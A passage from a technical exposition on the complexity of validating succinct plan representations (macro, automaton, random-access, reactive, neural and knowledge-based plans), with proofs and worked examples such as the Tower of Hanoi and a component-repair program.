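If the test fails, one can construct a permitted order in which the plan fails. For instance, if an action that makes p false could come before or after e, one can place it immediately before e. The converse is less obvious, because the test assumes that all the other actions can be carried out, which is part of what it is supposed to establish. Nebel and Bäckström resolve this by induction on the number of preconditions in the plan. If all the preconditions of one action are removed, the resulting plan still passes the test, so by the induction hypothesis all its actions can be carried out in every permitted order. The test therefore correctly identifies which facts are guaranteed to hold before each action in that plan. The removed preconditions also passed the test, so they hold whenever the action is carried out, and restoring them does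 not make the plan fail.

With conditional effects, validation becomes coNP-complete. Nebel and Bäckström state this for actions with several alternative rules, their way of writing conditional effects. The problem is in coNP because a single failing order is short evidence for a "no" answer and can be checked by running through the actions. It is hard because it can encode the question of whether a logical formula has no satisfying assignment, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. The formula consists of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", that must all be true together. For each variable $x_i$, the plan has one action that makes $x_i$ true and another that makes it false, with no constraint between them. Whichever comes last decides the value, so the permitted orders produce every possible assignment of truth values. After all of these actions, the plan has one action per clause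 with the conditional effect "if every part of this clause is false, make *broken* true". The fact *broken* is false at the start, and the goal is to make it true. Every order reaches the goal exactly if every assignment violates some clause, that is, if no assignment satisfies the formula.

The easy result for fixed effects also depends on asking about every order. Nebel and Bäckström prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a partially ordered plan has at least one order in which all actions are possible, even if their effects are fixed. As with macro plans, the difficulty also depends on what happens when an action fails. Dean and Boddy assumed that an action has no effect if its preconditions are not met, and asked whether a given fact holds after a given action in every order. Nebel and Bäckström show that this question is coNP-complete even if each action has a single precondition,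 makes it false and makes one other fact true. They require every action to be possible in every permitted order, partly because a failed attempt in the real world may have unintended effects.

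## Plans given by a rule that returns any chosen step

Macros shorten a plan by naming its repeated parts. A more general method replaces the list of actions with a procedure that takes a number t and returns the t-th action.

The binary counter has a simple rule of this kind. If t, written in binary, ends in z zeros, then step t is the action $a_{z+1}$. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, which ends in one zero, so step 6 is $a_2$. The number 1,000,000 ends in six zeros in binary, so step 1,000,000 is $a_7$. The rule works because the counter shows $t-1$ just before step t. Adding one turns the lowest 0 of $t-1$ into a 1 and the digits below it into 0s, so the digit that changes from 0 to 1 is the lowest 1 in t.

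Bäckström and Jonsson use the term "random-access representation" for a program that is at most polynomial in the size of the planning problem and returns the i-th action of a plan in polynomial time, for every i from 1 to the plan's length. In the version of Bäckström and colleagues, the program also returns a special "no such step" symbol for every other number. The same polynomial must apply to all planning problems, because for any single plan one could choose a polynomial large enough for the program to contain the full list of actions. The program must read i in polynomial time, so i has at most polynomially many digits and the plan can be at most exponentially long.

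Liberatore's 2005 paper *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems* had described nearly the same idea, with a logical circuit in place of a program and the length of the plan given separately. Liberatore also explains why a plan that is too long to carry out can still matter. If the goal is a forbidden state of some system, a plan proves that the system can reach it. An engineer may want to inspect that plan, which is possible only if it fits in a practical amount of storage.

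Every macro plan can serve as a random-access representation once the length of each macro's expansion is known. For example, the three parts of $M_3 = M_2, a_3, M_2$ have lengths 3, 1 and 3, so step 6 is the second step of the last part. That part is $M_2 = M_1, a_2, M_1$, and its second step is $a_2$. Each lookup goes down through the definitions once, so it takes polynomial time.

### Validation with "for every" and "there is"

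A random-access representation may stand for exponentially many steps, so stepping through the plan would take too long. However, one can describe a failure without mentioning states, as a step that needs a fact that an earlier step made false and no step in between restored.

To treat the starting state and the goal in the same way, add two artificial steps to a plan of length $\ell$. Step 0 has the complete starting state as its effects, and step $\ell + 1$ has the goal as its preconditions. Let l stand for a literal, so that $\neg l$ is its opposite. The plan is invalid exactly if

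$$\exists\, i<j,\ \exists\, l:\quad l \in \mathrm{pre}(a_j),\quad \neg l \in \mathrm{eff}(a_i),\quad \forall k \text{ with } i<k<j:\ l \notin \mathrm{eff}(a_k).$$

To prove this, suppose first that the plan fails, and let j be the first step whose preconditions do not all hold. Some literal l that $a_j$ needs is then false. Step 0 sets every fact, so some step before j was the last to set the fact in l. That step is i, and it made l false. Conversely, suppose that such i, j and l exist. If the plan reaches step j, then l is false there and $a_j$ is impossible. If it doesn't, it has already failed.

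In the seven-step counter plan, step 2 makes $x_1$ false and step 4 needs it to be true, but step 3 makes it true again. If step 4 were $a_2$ instead of $a_3$, it would need $x_2$ to be false. Step 2 makes $x_2$ true and step 3 doesn't change it, so i = 2 and j = 4 would show that the modified plan is invalid.

Negating the formula gives the condition for a valid plan:

$$\forall\, i<j,\ \forall\, l:\quad \text{if } l \in \mathrm{pre}(a_j) \text{ and } \neg l \in \mathrm{eff}(a_i),\ \text{ then } \exists k \text{ with } i<k<j:\ l \in \mathrm{eff}(a_k).$$

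This condition has the form "for every x there is a y such that a quick check succeeds", where x consists of i, j and l, and y is k. The check needs three lookups, and all the numbers have polynomially many digits, so validation is in Pi-2-p. The validator can find $\ell$ by binary search, since the procedure returns "no such step" for every number above $\ell$.

If the input might not be a proper representation, the validator has to check that too. Bäckström and colleagues state that this check is in coNP, which lies within Pi-2-p, so it does not make the problem harder. A single step number is enough to show that a program is not a proper representation, if the program runs too long on it, returns something that is not an action, or reports "no such step" although a later step exists.

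The argument requires each action to have the same effects in every state, so that a validator can tell whether a step makes l true by looking up that step alone. With conditional effects, this can depend on the state before the step, and so potentially on all the earlier steps. Validation is then PSPACE-complete. It is PSPACE-hard because the macro plan that runs a Turing machine by repeating the action *step* can be written even more simply as a lookup procedure that returns *step* for every number up to $2^k$. It is in PSPACE because a validator can still step through the plan in polynomial memory, as with macro plans. Liberatore's actions can be arbitrary polynomial-time functions of the state, so the Pi-2-p result does not apply to them either.

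### A plan that tests a formula

Bäckström and colleagues show that validation is also Pi-2-p-hard. They start with a formula of the form "for every $x_1, \dots, x_m$ there are $y_1, \dots, y_n$ such that φ", where φ is a list of h clauses that must all be true and each clause joins three literals with "or". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard Pi-2-p-complete problem. They use the formula to build a planning problem and a lookup procedure for a plan that is valid exactly if the formula is true. The version below is a slightly simpler one from *Automaton Plans* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, 2014).

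The plan consists of three nested loops. The outer loop uses a binary counter to run through all values of the x variables, and the middle loop does the same for the y variables. The inner loop goes through the clauses. The planning problem has the following actions, together with some extra facts that force them into the right order:

- *Start* makes the fact *all true so far* true.
- For each clause, one action records that its first literal is true, another that the second is the first true one, and another that only the third is true. A fourth action requires all three literals to be false, and makes *all true so far* false.
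- *End-yes* requires *all true so far* and makes the fact *found* true. *End-no* requires *all true so far* to be false.
- *Next y* adds one to the y counter. When all its digits are 1, *reset y* returns them to 0.
- *Next x* requires *found*, makes it false again and adds one to the x counter.

The goal requires that the x counter has reached its last value, that the middle loop is complete for that value, and that *found* is true.

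Testing one assignment takes $h + 2$ steps, and *next y* or *reset y* follows each test. One pass through the middle loop has $2^n(h+3)$ steps, and the whole plan has $2^m(2^n(h+3) + 1) - 1$. Because these lengths are fixed, the lookup procedure can compute every variable's value at step t by division. It then evaluates the relevant clause, or all the clauses if step t ends a test, and returns the matching action.

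For example, the formula "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)" is true because y can be the opposite of x. Its clauses have two literals to keep the example small. With $m = n = 1$ and $h = 2$, the plan has 21 steps. To look up step 19, the procedure divides 18 by 11, which gives 1 with remainder 7, so x = 1. It then divides 7 by 5, which gives 1 with remainder 2, so y = 1. A final remainder of 0 means *start*, 1 means the first clause, and 2 means the second clause. The second clause is false when both variables are 1, so the procedure returns the action that records that the clause is false.

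Since the procedure always picks the action that fits the current values, only the requirement for *found* can fail. Suppose we change the second clause to "x or not y". If x = 0, no value of y makes both clauses true, so *end-yes* does not occur in the first ten steps. The plan then fails at step 11, *next x*, which requires *found*. In general, *found* is true at the end of every middle loop exactly if, for every assignment to the x variables, some assignment to the y variables makes every clause true.

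Writing down both the planning problem and the lookup procedure takes polynomial time, so validation is Pi-2-p-hard. Looking up any one step of this plan is easy, but it is hard to find out whether *end-yes* occurs in each of exponentially many stretches, each exponentially long.

### Automaton plans

A lookup procedure can be any fast program, and a reader may learn little from its text about how the plan works. *From Macro Plans to Automata Plans* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, 2012) proposes a more structured format that adds parameters and branches to macro plans. An automaton plan is a hierarchy of small machines, each with a fixed number of parameters and a finite number of internal states. A machine reads its parameter values in order, and each move between states can output actions and calls to other machines. The arguments in these actions and calls are constants or copies of the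 machine's own parameters. No machine may call itself, directly or through others. The plan specifies a root machine and its parameter values. Replacing each call with the called machine's output until only actions remain gives one explicit plan.

A macro is a machine without parameters. For the Tower of Hanoi, macros need a separate definition for each pair of starting and final pegs, but one machine per disc is enough. Let $H_i[a,b,c]$ carry the $i$ smallest discs from peg a to peg b with the help of peg c. For $i \ge 2$, its output is

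$$H_{i-1}[a,c,b],\quad \text{move disc } i \text{ from } a \text{ to } b,\quad H_{i-1}[c,b,a],$$

and $H_1[a,b,c]$ just moves disc 1 from a to b. To carry three discs from peg 1 to peg 3, the root is $H_3[1,3,2]$. It calls $H_2[1,2,3]$, moves disc 3 from peg 1 to peg 3 and calls $H_2[2,3,1]$. The full expansion is:

| Step | Move | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | disc 1 from peg 1 to peg 3 | $H_2[1,2,3]$ |
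| 2 | disc 2 from peg 1 to peg 2 | $H_2[1,2,3]$ |
| 3 | disc 1 from peg 3 to peg 2 | $H_2[1,2,3]$ |
| 4 | disc 3 from peg 1 to peg 3 | $H_3[1,3,2]$ |
| 5 | disc 1 from peg 2 to peg 1 | $H_2[2,3,1]$ |
| 6 | disc 2 from peg 2 to peg 3 | $H_2[2,3,1]$ |
| 7 | disc 1 from peg 1 to peg 3 | $H_2[2,3,1]$ |

With 64 discs, the plan needs 64 machines, compared with up to 384 non-empty macros, six for each disc.

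This example uses parameters but no branches, while a delivery example from Bäckström and colleagues uses both. One machine outputs a plan for moving a package by truck, and its parameters include the locations of the truck and the package. If these two locations differ, the machine first outputs an action that drives the truck to the package. It then outputs actions that load the package, drive to the destination and unload. The machine compares its parameters and has no access to the state of the world. If it is given the wrong location for the truck, it outputs the same plan as if the truck were there, and that plan is invalid.

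### Validating automaton plans

Bäckström and colleagues prove that validating automaton plans is Pi-2-p-complete. To show membership in the class, they use the result for lookup procedures, but they first have to make steps easy to look up. The truck machine outputs three or four actions depending on its parameters, so the position of every later step depends on how often trucks had to drive. Bäckström and colleagues therefore pad each machine's output to a fixed upper bound with actions that have no preconditions or effects. Steps are then easy to look up because every machine's output length is known, and the padded plan is valid exactly if the original is. In their small example, padding lengthens a plan from three actions to 1,728.

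The hardness proof expresses the formula-testing plan as an automaton plan. The machine for each digit of a counter takes the higher digits as parameters. It calls the machine for the next lower digit with a 0 appended to them, outputs the action that sets its own digit to 1, and calls the lower machine again with a 1 appended. This is the same pattern as the counter macro $M_i = M_{i-1}, a_i, M_{i-1}$, except that the two calls have different arguments. At the bottom, each clause has two machines, which read the complete assignment and output the action that fits it. The plan switches from one to the other after the first false clause, which records whether *end-yes* or *end-no* should come last. The whole plan has only $m + n + 2h + 2$ machines.

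A validator needs one summary per macro, but it may need a separate summary of a machine for each combination of parameter values. The formula-testing plan calls its clause machines with up to $2^{m+n}$ combinations. Validation stays easy when there are few different calls, because each can be turned into a macro. In the Tower of Hanoi, the three pegs have six possible orders, so 64 discs give at most 384 different calls.

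The difference in difficulty implies that automaton plans are more powerful than macro plans. Every macro plan is already an automaton plan, but a polynomial-time method for converting automaton plans into macro plans would make it possible to validate an automaton plan in polynomial time, by converting it and validating the result. Bäckström and colleagues point out that P would then equal Pi-2-p, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

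That argument leaves open whether a short macro plan always exists, even if it is hard to find. The 2012 paper shows that sometimes none exists, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. For each n, Bäckström and colleagues construct a planning problem whose only plan tests every list of three-literal clauses on n variables in turn. Each list has its own stretch of the plan, in which a certain action occurs exactly if some assignment makes all the clauses true. An automaton plan of polynomial size can represent this plan. With a macro plan, one can decide in polynomial time whether an action occurs between two given steps. A short macro plan for each n could therefore be used to decide every such list in polynomial time, and by a theorem of Karp and Lipton, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. For automaton plans, deciding whether an action occurs between two given steps is NP-hard.

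All the machines in this construction have fixed output lengths, so the plan also has a random-access representation. Therefore, unless the hierarchy collapses, some plans have short random-access representations but no short macro plans, which answers a question Bäckström and Jonsson had left open.

### Automaton plans compared with lookup procedures

If each machine's output has the same length whatever its parameters, one can look up a step just as in a macro plan. Bäckström and colleagues prove that such automaton plans convert to random-access representations in polynomial time, but leave open how the two formats are related in general. A few short arguments settle much of that question.

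No polynomial-time algorithm can convert every automaton plan to a random-access representation unless P = NP. Let a and b be actions that do nothing, and take a formula with n variables. Machines like those above can run through all $2^n$ assignments, outputting a twice for each assignment that makes the formula true and once for every other assignment. The root then adds $2^{n+1}$ copies of b. If N assignments make the formula true, the first b is at step $2^n + N + 1$. With a random-access representation, binary search would find this step in a number of lookups roughly proportional to n, which gives N. A polynomial-time conversion would therefore make it possible to decide in polynomial time whether any assignment makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem.

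This plan has a short random-access representation, which only has to store the number N. The argument shows that such a representation can be hard to compute, but not whether every automaton plan has one.

Conversely, a lookup procedure can always be converted into an automaton plan in polynomial time. As Liberatore notes, polynomial-time functions correspond to circuits of polynomial size. A circuit is a list of simple operations, each of which combines one or two earlier bits into a new one. In the automaton plan, each operation becomes a machine whose parameters are the digits of t and the results so far. The machine reads the bits it needs and calls the next machine with the new result appended. The last machine outputs the action for step t, and counter machines above them run through all values of t in order. If the plan's length is not a power of two, the root machine divides the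 plan into stretches whose lengths are powers of two. Each machine's output has a fixed length, so automaton plans with this property can represent exactly the same plans as lookup procedures, with at most a polynomial difference in size.

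## Plans that pick each action from the current state or from what is known

A lookup procedure computes step t from the number t alone, while a thermostat, a robot controller or a chess program picks its next action from the current situation. A rule for choosing actions this way can be very short, but working out what it does at step 1,000 generally requires knowing the state after step 999.

### Sequential-access representations

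Bäckström and Jonsson define a sequential-access representation as a program that takes no input and outputs the actions of a plan in order. The program's size, its memory use and the time it takes to produce each action must all stay below a fixed polynomial in the size of the planning problem. The program can store information between actions, including the current state of the world, since it can compute the effects of the actions it outputs.

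Every lookup procedure gives a sequential-access representation, because a program can use it to look up step 1, then step 2, and so on. Bäckström and colleagues also get one from automaton plans, using a stack to record the unfinished machines.

The reverse is not always possible, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Bäckström and Jonsson show this with a problem much like the one that separated automaton plans from macro plans. Its only plan tests every list of three-literal clauses in turn. Each test ends, at a fixed step number, with one action if some assignment makes all the clauses true and a different action if none does. A sequential program can easily output the right action, because it has just tried every assignment and only has to store whether one worked. A lookup procedure given the same step number would have to decide in polynomial time whether the clauses can all be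 true together.

### Reactive plans

A reactive plan, or policy, is a rule that maps each state to the next action and is applied repeatedly until the goal holds. In the binary counter, for example, the rule "find the lowest false digit i and take $a_i$" produces the whole sequence of actions.

A reactive plan has no memory of its own, so it always picks the same action in the same state. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever. A valid reactive plan therefore never visits a state twice, and with $n$ facts it takes fewer than $2^n$ steps. A single reactive plan can also supply a different explicit plan for each starting state.

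A table with one row per state could have $2^n$ rows, so a compact reactive plan has to compute its choice. Bäckström and colleagues give what they consider the simplest example. Number the actions of the planning problem and proceed as follows:

1. If the current state satisfies the goal, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the possible action with the lowest number and return to step 1. If no action is possible, the plan fails.

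Suppose a robot is outside a closed door and its goal is to be inside. It can open the door if the door is closed, and it can walk in or close the door if the door is open. At each step, it follows the rule "take the first action in the list that is currently possible". If the list is "open, walk in, close", the robot opens the door and walks in. If the list is "open, close, walk in", it opens and closes the door forever. The rule has the same text in both cases, so a validator has to work out how it interacts with the listed actions.

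### Validating the lowest-number rule is PSPACE-hard

The proof again starts from a deterministic Turing machine that solves a PSPACE problem in polynomial memory. It uses a slightly simplified version of Bylander's planning problem for that machine. Each group of conditional effects in the earlier action *step* becomes a separate STRIPS action, and the conditions become its preconditions.

Exactly one action is possible while the machine is running, and none is possible once it has halted. The rule of taking the lowest-numbered possible action therefore makes the same choice however the actions are numbered. Following the rule carries out the machine's computation, and it reaches the goal if and only if the machine accepts its input.

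Writing down the planning problem takes polynomial time, so validating the lowest-number rule is PSPACE-hard. The problem for the earlier example machine has 410 facts and 2,400 actions.

The macro plan that runs a Turing machine is hard to validate because it contains an action whose effects depend on the state. Here the effects are fixed, but the choice of action depends on the state, which is enough to make validation just as hard.

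The lowest-number rule is a valid plan for every solvable problem of this kind, and it gives the shortest plan, since there is only one. But knowing that the rule is valid for a particular problem requires knowing that the problem is solvable. The rule contains no information about that, whereas an explicit plan would record the whole computation.

The same proof works for any rule that takes a possible action whenever there is one, such as "take the possible action with the highest number", because all such rules behave identically on these problems. Validating plans in a format is therefore PSPACE-hard if at least one such rule can be written in that format in polynomial time. This also shows that automaton plans cannot replace sequential-access representations in general. Bäckström and colleagues point out that if these problems always had automaton plans of polynomial size, one could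 decide whether a problem is solvable by guessing such a plan and validating it. PSPACE would then equal the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, and the hierarchy would collapse.

Bäckström and Jonsson describe another program that meets the definition without containing any information about the solution, and they call it "to some extent a nonsense algorithm". It works on reversible planning problems, in which there is always an action that undoes the previous one. The program repeatedly outputs an action and then one that undoes it, while running an ordinary planning algorithm in the background. Once the planning algorithm has found the next useful action, the program outputs that too. The program always outputs its next action quickly, and it eventually reaches the goal if the problem is solvable. Deciding whether a reversible problem is solvable is PSPACE-complete, so validating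 this program is PSPACE-hard.

### Validation in polynomial memory

Polynomial memory is enough to validate a sequential-access representation or a reactive plan. The validator simulates the run and counts the steps:

1. Store the starting state, the initial contents of the program's memory, and a counter set to 0.
2. If the program has stopped, accept if the current state satisfies the goal and reject if it does not.
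3. Otherwise, compute the next action. Reject if its preconditions fail.
4. Update the state and the program's memory, and add 1 to the counter. Reject if the counter exceeds the number of possible configurations. Otherwise return to step 2.

A configuration consists of the state of the world and the contents of the program's memory, including its current position in the code. With $n$ facts and $m$ bits of memory, there are at most $2^{n+m}$ configurations. A run that is still going after $2^{n+m}$ steps has repeated a configuration and will never end, so the validator can reject it. Counting the steps takes only $n+m+1$ bits.

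For a reactive plan, $m = 0$. In the example with 410 facts, a run could last up to about $2.6 \times 10^{123}$ steps, but the validator can count them with 411 bits.

Validation is therefore in PSPACE, and by the previous proof it is PSPACE-complete. The upper bound covers sequential-access representations, controllers with a finite number of internal states, and reactive plans computed by any circuit or program that uses polynomial memory. It also holds if actions have conditional effects. If an action can have several outcomes, the validator guesses them one at a time and looks for a run that fails. The midpoint search from the proof for plan existence can replace the guessing and also uses polynomial memory.

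Without a limit on the program's memory, validation would be undecidable. Bäckström and Jonsson include this limit in their 2012 definition, but the definition in *Automaton Plans* limits only the program's size and the time it takes to output each action. Suppose a program repeatedly simulates one move of an arbitrary Turing machine and outputs an action that does nothing, stopping when the machine halts. Each action takes little time to output, but the simulated tape can grow without limit. If the goal already holds at the start, the output is a valid plan exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every machine.

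PSPACE-hardness matters less if the run is short. Validating a reactive plan that reaches the goal after 1,000 steps takes only 1,000 rounds of simulation, however many facts there are. More generally, validation takes polynomial time if the input includes a step limit written in unary and each choice of action takes polynomial time.

This changes if a formula describes the possible starting states and the policy has to reach the goal from all of them within the step limit. Validation is then in coNP, because a single starting state from which the policy fails is short evidence for a "no" answer. It is also coNP-hard, even for one-step plans, because a policy can check whether the starting state satisfies another formula, take a useless action if it does, and reach the goal otherwise. Such a policy works from every state exactly when that formula has no satisfying assignment.

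### Policies computed by neural networks

A neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action is also a reactive plan. Many networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output $\max(0, \text{sum})$, a function known as ReLU.

The lowest-number rule is easy to write as such a network. If an action requires the facts $x$, $y$ and $z$ to be true, one unit computes

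$$\max(0,\ x + y + z - 2).$$

If true is 1 and false is 0, the result is 1 when all three preconditions hold and 0 otherwise. For a negative precondition, $1 - x$ replaces $x$. The lowest-number rule follows from multiplying each unit's output by a weight that is larger for lower-numbered actions and choosing the action with the largest result.

For the Turing machine above, the network needs 410 inputs and 2,400 ReLU units, which makes it far smaller than many networks in everyday use. Validating neural policies is therefore PSPACE-hard even from a single starting state. The problem is also in PSPACE if the network's numbers have polynomially many digits.

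Most practical tools solve an easier problem. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes step-wise verification, which checks whether a policy can pick an unsafe action in a given set of situations and ignores what happens afterwards. According to the survey, step-wise tools are the most mature ones for policies learned by trial and error. In one example, a robot uses distance measurements from a laser scanner to choose between moving forward, left and right. The goal is to prove that the robot never moves forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if the measurements contain a limited amount of noise.

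One method translates the network, the set of inputs and the negation of the desired property into a list of constraints. A solution is an input for which the policy picks an unsafe action. If there is none, the policy is safe for every input in the set. The difficulty comes from the number of inputs, since running the network on any one of them is easy. Each ReLU unit can be zero or positive, so a network with $h$ units can have up to $2^h$ patterns of zero and positive units.

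A step-wise proof does not show that a plan is valid. In the door example, opening and closing the door are each harmless, so a policy that alternates between them would pass any check for unsafe actions, but the robot would never get inside.

To prove that a policy reaches its goal, one has to include the effects of its actions. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) considers systems of the form

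$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $f$ describes how the world responds. The task is to show that the system reaches a goal region and avoids unsafe regions. With ReLU units, one can write the exact question as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A direct encoding of $k$ steps contains $k$ copies of the network. For a network with 2,400 ReLU units, a 20-step encoding would have 48,000 of them.

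Because exact verification takes so much computation, many verifiers replace the network's exact behaviour with looser constraints that are easier to solve. These constraints allow everything the network can do and possibly more. If they allow no unsafe behaviour, the policy is safe. If they do allow unsafe behaviour, the verifier cannot certify the policy, even though it may be safe.

Testing in simulation avoids this computation but gives a weaker result. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that the usefulness of formal proofs depends on the network's architecture, the model of the system and the set of states considered. Simulation scales better to complicated systems, but its conclusions depend on how well the tests cover the conditions the policy will meet. For example, if a policy succeeds in 3,000 independent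 random tests, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in less than about 0.1 per cent of cases drawn in the same way. Plan validation requires that it never fails.

### Programs that test what the agent knows

The policies discussed so far have access to the full state, but an agent often knows only part of it and has to learn more by carrying out tests. In *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*, Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020) study plans for a single agent in this position. The plans are knowledge-based programs, which computer scientists first developed for distributed systems. They contain actions, "if" statements and while-loops, with conditions about the agent's knowledge, such as "if I know that p".

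A belief state represents the agent's knowledge as the set of all states that could be the real one. The agent knows p if p is true in every state in this set, and considers p possible if p is true in at least one of them. After an action, the new belief state contains every possible outcome of the action from every state in the old one. After an observation, the agent removes the states that do not fit it.

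Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, give the example of a system with three components. The agent can test a component to find out whether it works, and can repair it. For each component $i$ in turn, the program does the following:

1. If I do not know whether component $i$ works, test it.
2. If I know that component $i$ is broken, repair it.

Suppose the agent knows at the start that component 1 works if and only if components 2 and 3 both work, and that at least one of those two is broken. In the table, 010 means that component 2 works and the other two are broken.

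| Action | Reason | Belief state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | starting knowledge | 010, 001, 000 |
| repair 1 | component 1 is known to be broken | 110, 101, 100 |
| test 2 | component 2 may or may not work | 110 if it works; 101, 100 if it is broken |
| if 2 works: repair 3 | component 3 is known to be broken | 111 |
| if 2 is broken: repair 2 | component 2 is known to be broken | 111, 110 |
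| then test 3 | component 3 may or may not work | 111 if it works; 110 if it is broken |
| if 3 is broken: repair 3 | component 3 is known to be broken | 111 |

The program never tests component 1, and it tests component 3 only if component 2 turns out to be broken. If component 2 is not broken, the agent can infer that component 3 is.

An ordinary policy can branch only on the result of the test just carried out. The equivalent policy for this starting knowledge is "repair 1, then test 2; if 2 is broken, repair 2, test 3, and repair 3 if it is broken; if 2 works, repair 3". The inferences are already built into the order of the actions. With different starting knowledge, this policy might repair components that work, while the knowledge-based program would adapt without any change to its text.

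### Expressive power, size and cost of execution

Knowledge-based programs and ordinary policies can solve the same problems. Zanuttini and colleagues prove that if some policy is certain to reach the goal within a fixed number of steps, a knowledge-based program without loops can do so too. A knowledge-based program cannot react differently to two observations that leave the agent with the same knowledge, as an ordinary policy can, but it doesn't need to in order to reach the goal, because the belief state determines which future plans will work. Conversely, one can turn a valid knowledge-based program into an ordinary policy by going through all its possible runs and evaluating its knowledge tests in advance.

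However, the ordinary policy may be exponentially larger. To prove this, Zanuttini and colleagues construct a problem with a hidden formula, a list of three-literal clauses on $n$ variables. There are $8\binom{n}{3}$ possible clauses, and the agent can test whether each one is in the formula. It can also set the variables, whose original values it never sees. Finally, it must declare the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable. If it declares "satisfiable", the current values must make the formula true. If it declares "unsatisfiable", the original values must have made the formula false. Since the agent does not know the original values, it can safely declare "unsatisfiable" only if no assignment makes the formula true.

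A short knowledge-based program solves the problem:

1. Test every possible clause.
2. If I consider it possible that the formula is true, go through the variables in order. Set each one to true if I consider it possible that this variable and the formula are both true, and to false otherwise. Then declare "satisfiable".
3. Otherwise, declare "unsatisfiable".

For $n = 10$ there are 960 possible clauses, and the program takes at most 971 actions. The goal includes a deadline just after that many actions, so a policy cannot try every assignment one by one.

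Suppose that for every $n$ there were an ordinary policy of polynomial size that solves the problem and picks each action in polynomial time. Running this policy on a formula and reading its final declaration would then decide in polynomial time whether the formula is satisfiable. The polynomial hierarchy would therefore collapse, by the Karp-Lipton theorem. The argument applies to any policy that computes its next action quickly from the history, including a neural network.

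Each step of the shorter program takes more work. An ordinary policy looks up the last test result, while a knowledge-based program may have to make difficult inferences. In Minesweeper, for example, a knowledge-based program can contain the instruction "click on every square that I know has no mine", but deciding whether there is such a square is coNP-complete.

Zanuttini and colleagues show that finding the next action of a knowledge-based program is complete for Theta-2-p, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of calls to a solver for NP problems. They argue that this complexity is often acceptable because modern solvers for logical formulas are fast. Otherwise, one can convert the program into an ordinary policy before using it, but the policy may be much larger.

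### Validating knowledge-based programs

A knowledge-based program is valid if every possible run ends, takes only actions that are possible at the time, and finishes in a state that satisfies the goal. The difficulty of validation depends on both the tests and the loops:

| | Without while-loops | With while-loops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Knowledge-based program | Pi-2-p-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

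Lang and Zanuttini note in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2012) that validating an ordinary policy without loops is in coNP. A failing run is short evidence that the policy is invalid, and a validator can check it quickly by following the observations. They also note that an ordinary policy of size $|\pi|$ that uses $n$ facts has at most $|\pi| 2^n$ configurations. If the policy has loops, a validator can therefore guess a failing run and count its steps in polynomial memory, as for reactive plans.

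For a knowledge-based program without loops, a failing run is still short but harder to check. The validator has to confirm that the program would have taken the branches in that run, which depends on what the agent knew. A single state that fits the history and in which p is false shows that the agent did not know p, but showing that the agent did know p requires ruling out every such state.

The "for every" quantifier in Pi-2-p ranges over the possible runs, and the "there is" quantifier ranges over the states the agent considers possible at a given moment.

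The proof that validation is Pi-2-p-hard starts from a formula of the form "for every $x_1, \dots, x_p$ there are $y_1, \dots, y_q$ such that φ". The agent initially knows nothing about the variables' values. The program observes $x_1, \dots, x_p$ and then, if the agent considers φ possible, takes an action that achieves the goal. Otherwise it stops without achieving the goal. The agent considers φ possible exactly if some values of $y_1, \dots, y_q$ make φ true given the observed values. The program is therefore valid exactly if the formula is true.

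With the earlier example formula, "(x or y) and (not x or not y)", the agent considers φ possible whichever value of x it observes, so the program is valid. If the second clause is instead "x or not y", an agent that observes x to be false knows that φ is false, and the program stops without reaching the goal.

To show that validation is in Pi-2-p, Lang and Zanuttini describe an algorithm that looks for a failing run by guessing the observations. Writing down the belief state after each action could take exponential space, so the algorithm keeps the whole history as one formula, with a separate copy of each fact for each point in time. This formula stays polynomial in size, and a solver for NP problems can answer every question about what the agent knows. If such questions are easy for a class of problems, validation for that class is in coNP.

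### What a while-loop adds

Any non-empty set of states can be a belief state, so $n$ facts give $2^n$ states but $2^{2^n} - 1$ belief states. That is 15 belief states for $n = 2$ and 4,294,967,295 for $n = 5$. A loop whose condition depends on the agent's knowledge can go through all of them before it stops.

Zanuttini and colleagues construct a program that does this, using the belief state as a counter. The program goes through the belief states in an order in which each differs from the last by a single state. With two facts, the order begins

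$$\{11\},\ \{10, 11\},\ \{10\},\ \{01, 10\},\ \{01, 10, 11\},\ \dots$$

and ends with {00}. To add a state to the set, the agent takes an action that either changes the facts to that state or does nothing, without learning which of these happened. To remove a state, it takes an action that changes the facts only if they are in that state, and turns them into another state that is already in the set. Knowledge tests determine which state to add or remove next.

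The program uses $4n + 1$ facts, including some extra ones to keep track of its work, but its size is polynomial in $n$. For $n = 10$, it uses 41 facts and passes through about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$ belief states. An ordinary policy with 41 facts has at most $|\pi| 2^{41}$ configurations, so its size would have to exceed $10^{295}$ for a terminating run this long. This gap in size does not depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

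The proof that validation is EXPSPACE-hard relies on the same counter. Zanuttini and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether a planning problem has a plan that works without observations, which is known to be EXPSPACE-complete. They turn the planning problem into a knowledge-based program that repeatedly takes an arbitrary action from it and advances the counter. The loop ends when the agent knows that it has reached the original goal or when the counter runs out. The program is written to fail if the agent knows that it has reached that goal and to succeed otherwise, so it is valid exactly if the planning problem has no such plan. The counter runs long enough to cover every plan that needs checking, because a plan that produces the same belief state twice can be shortened.

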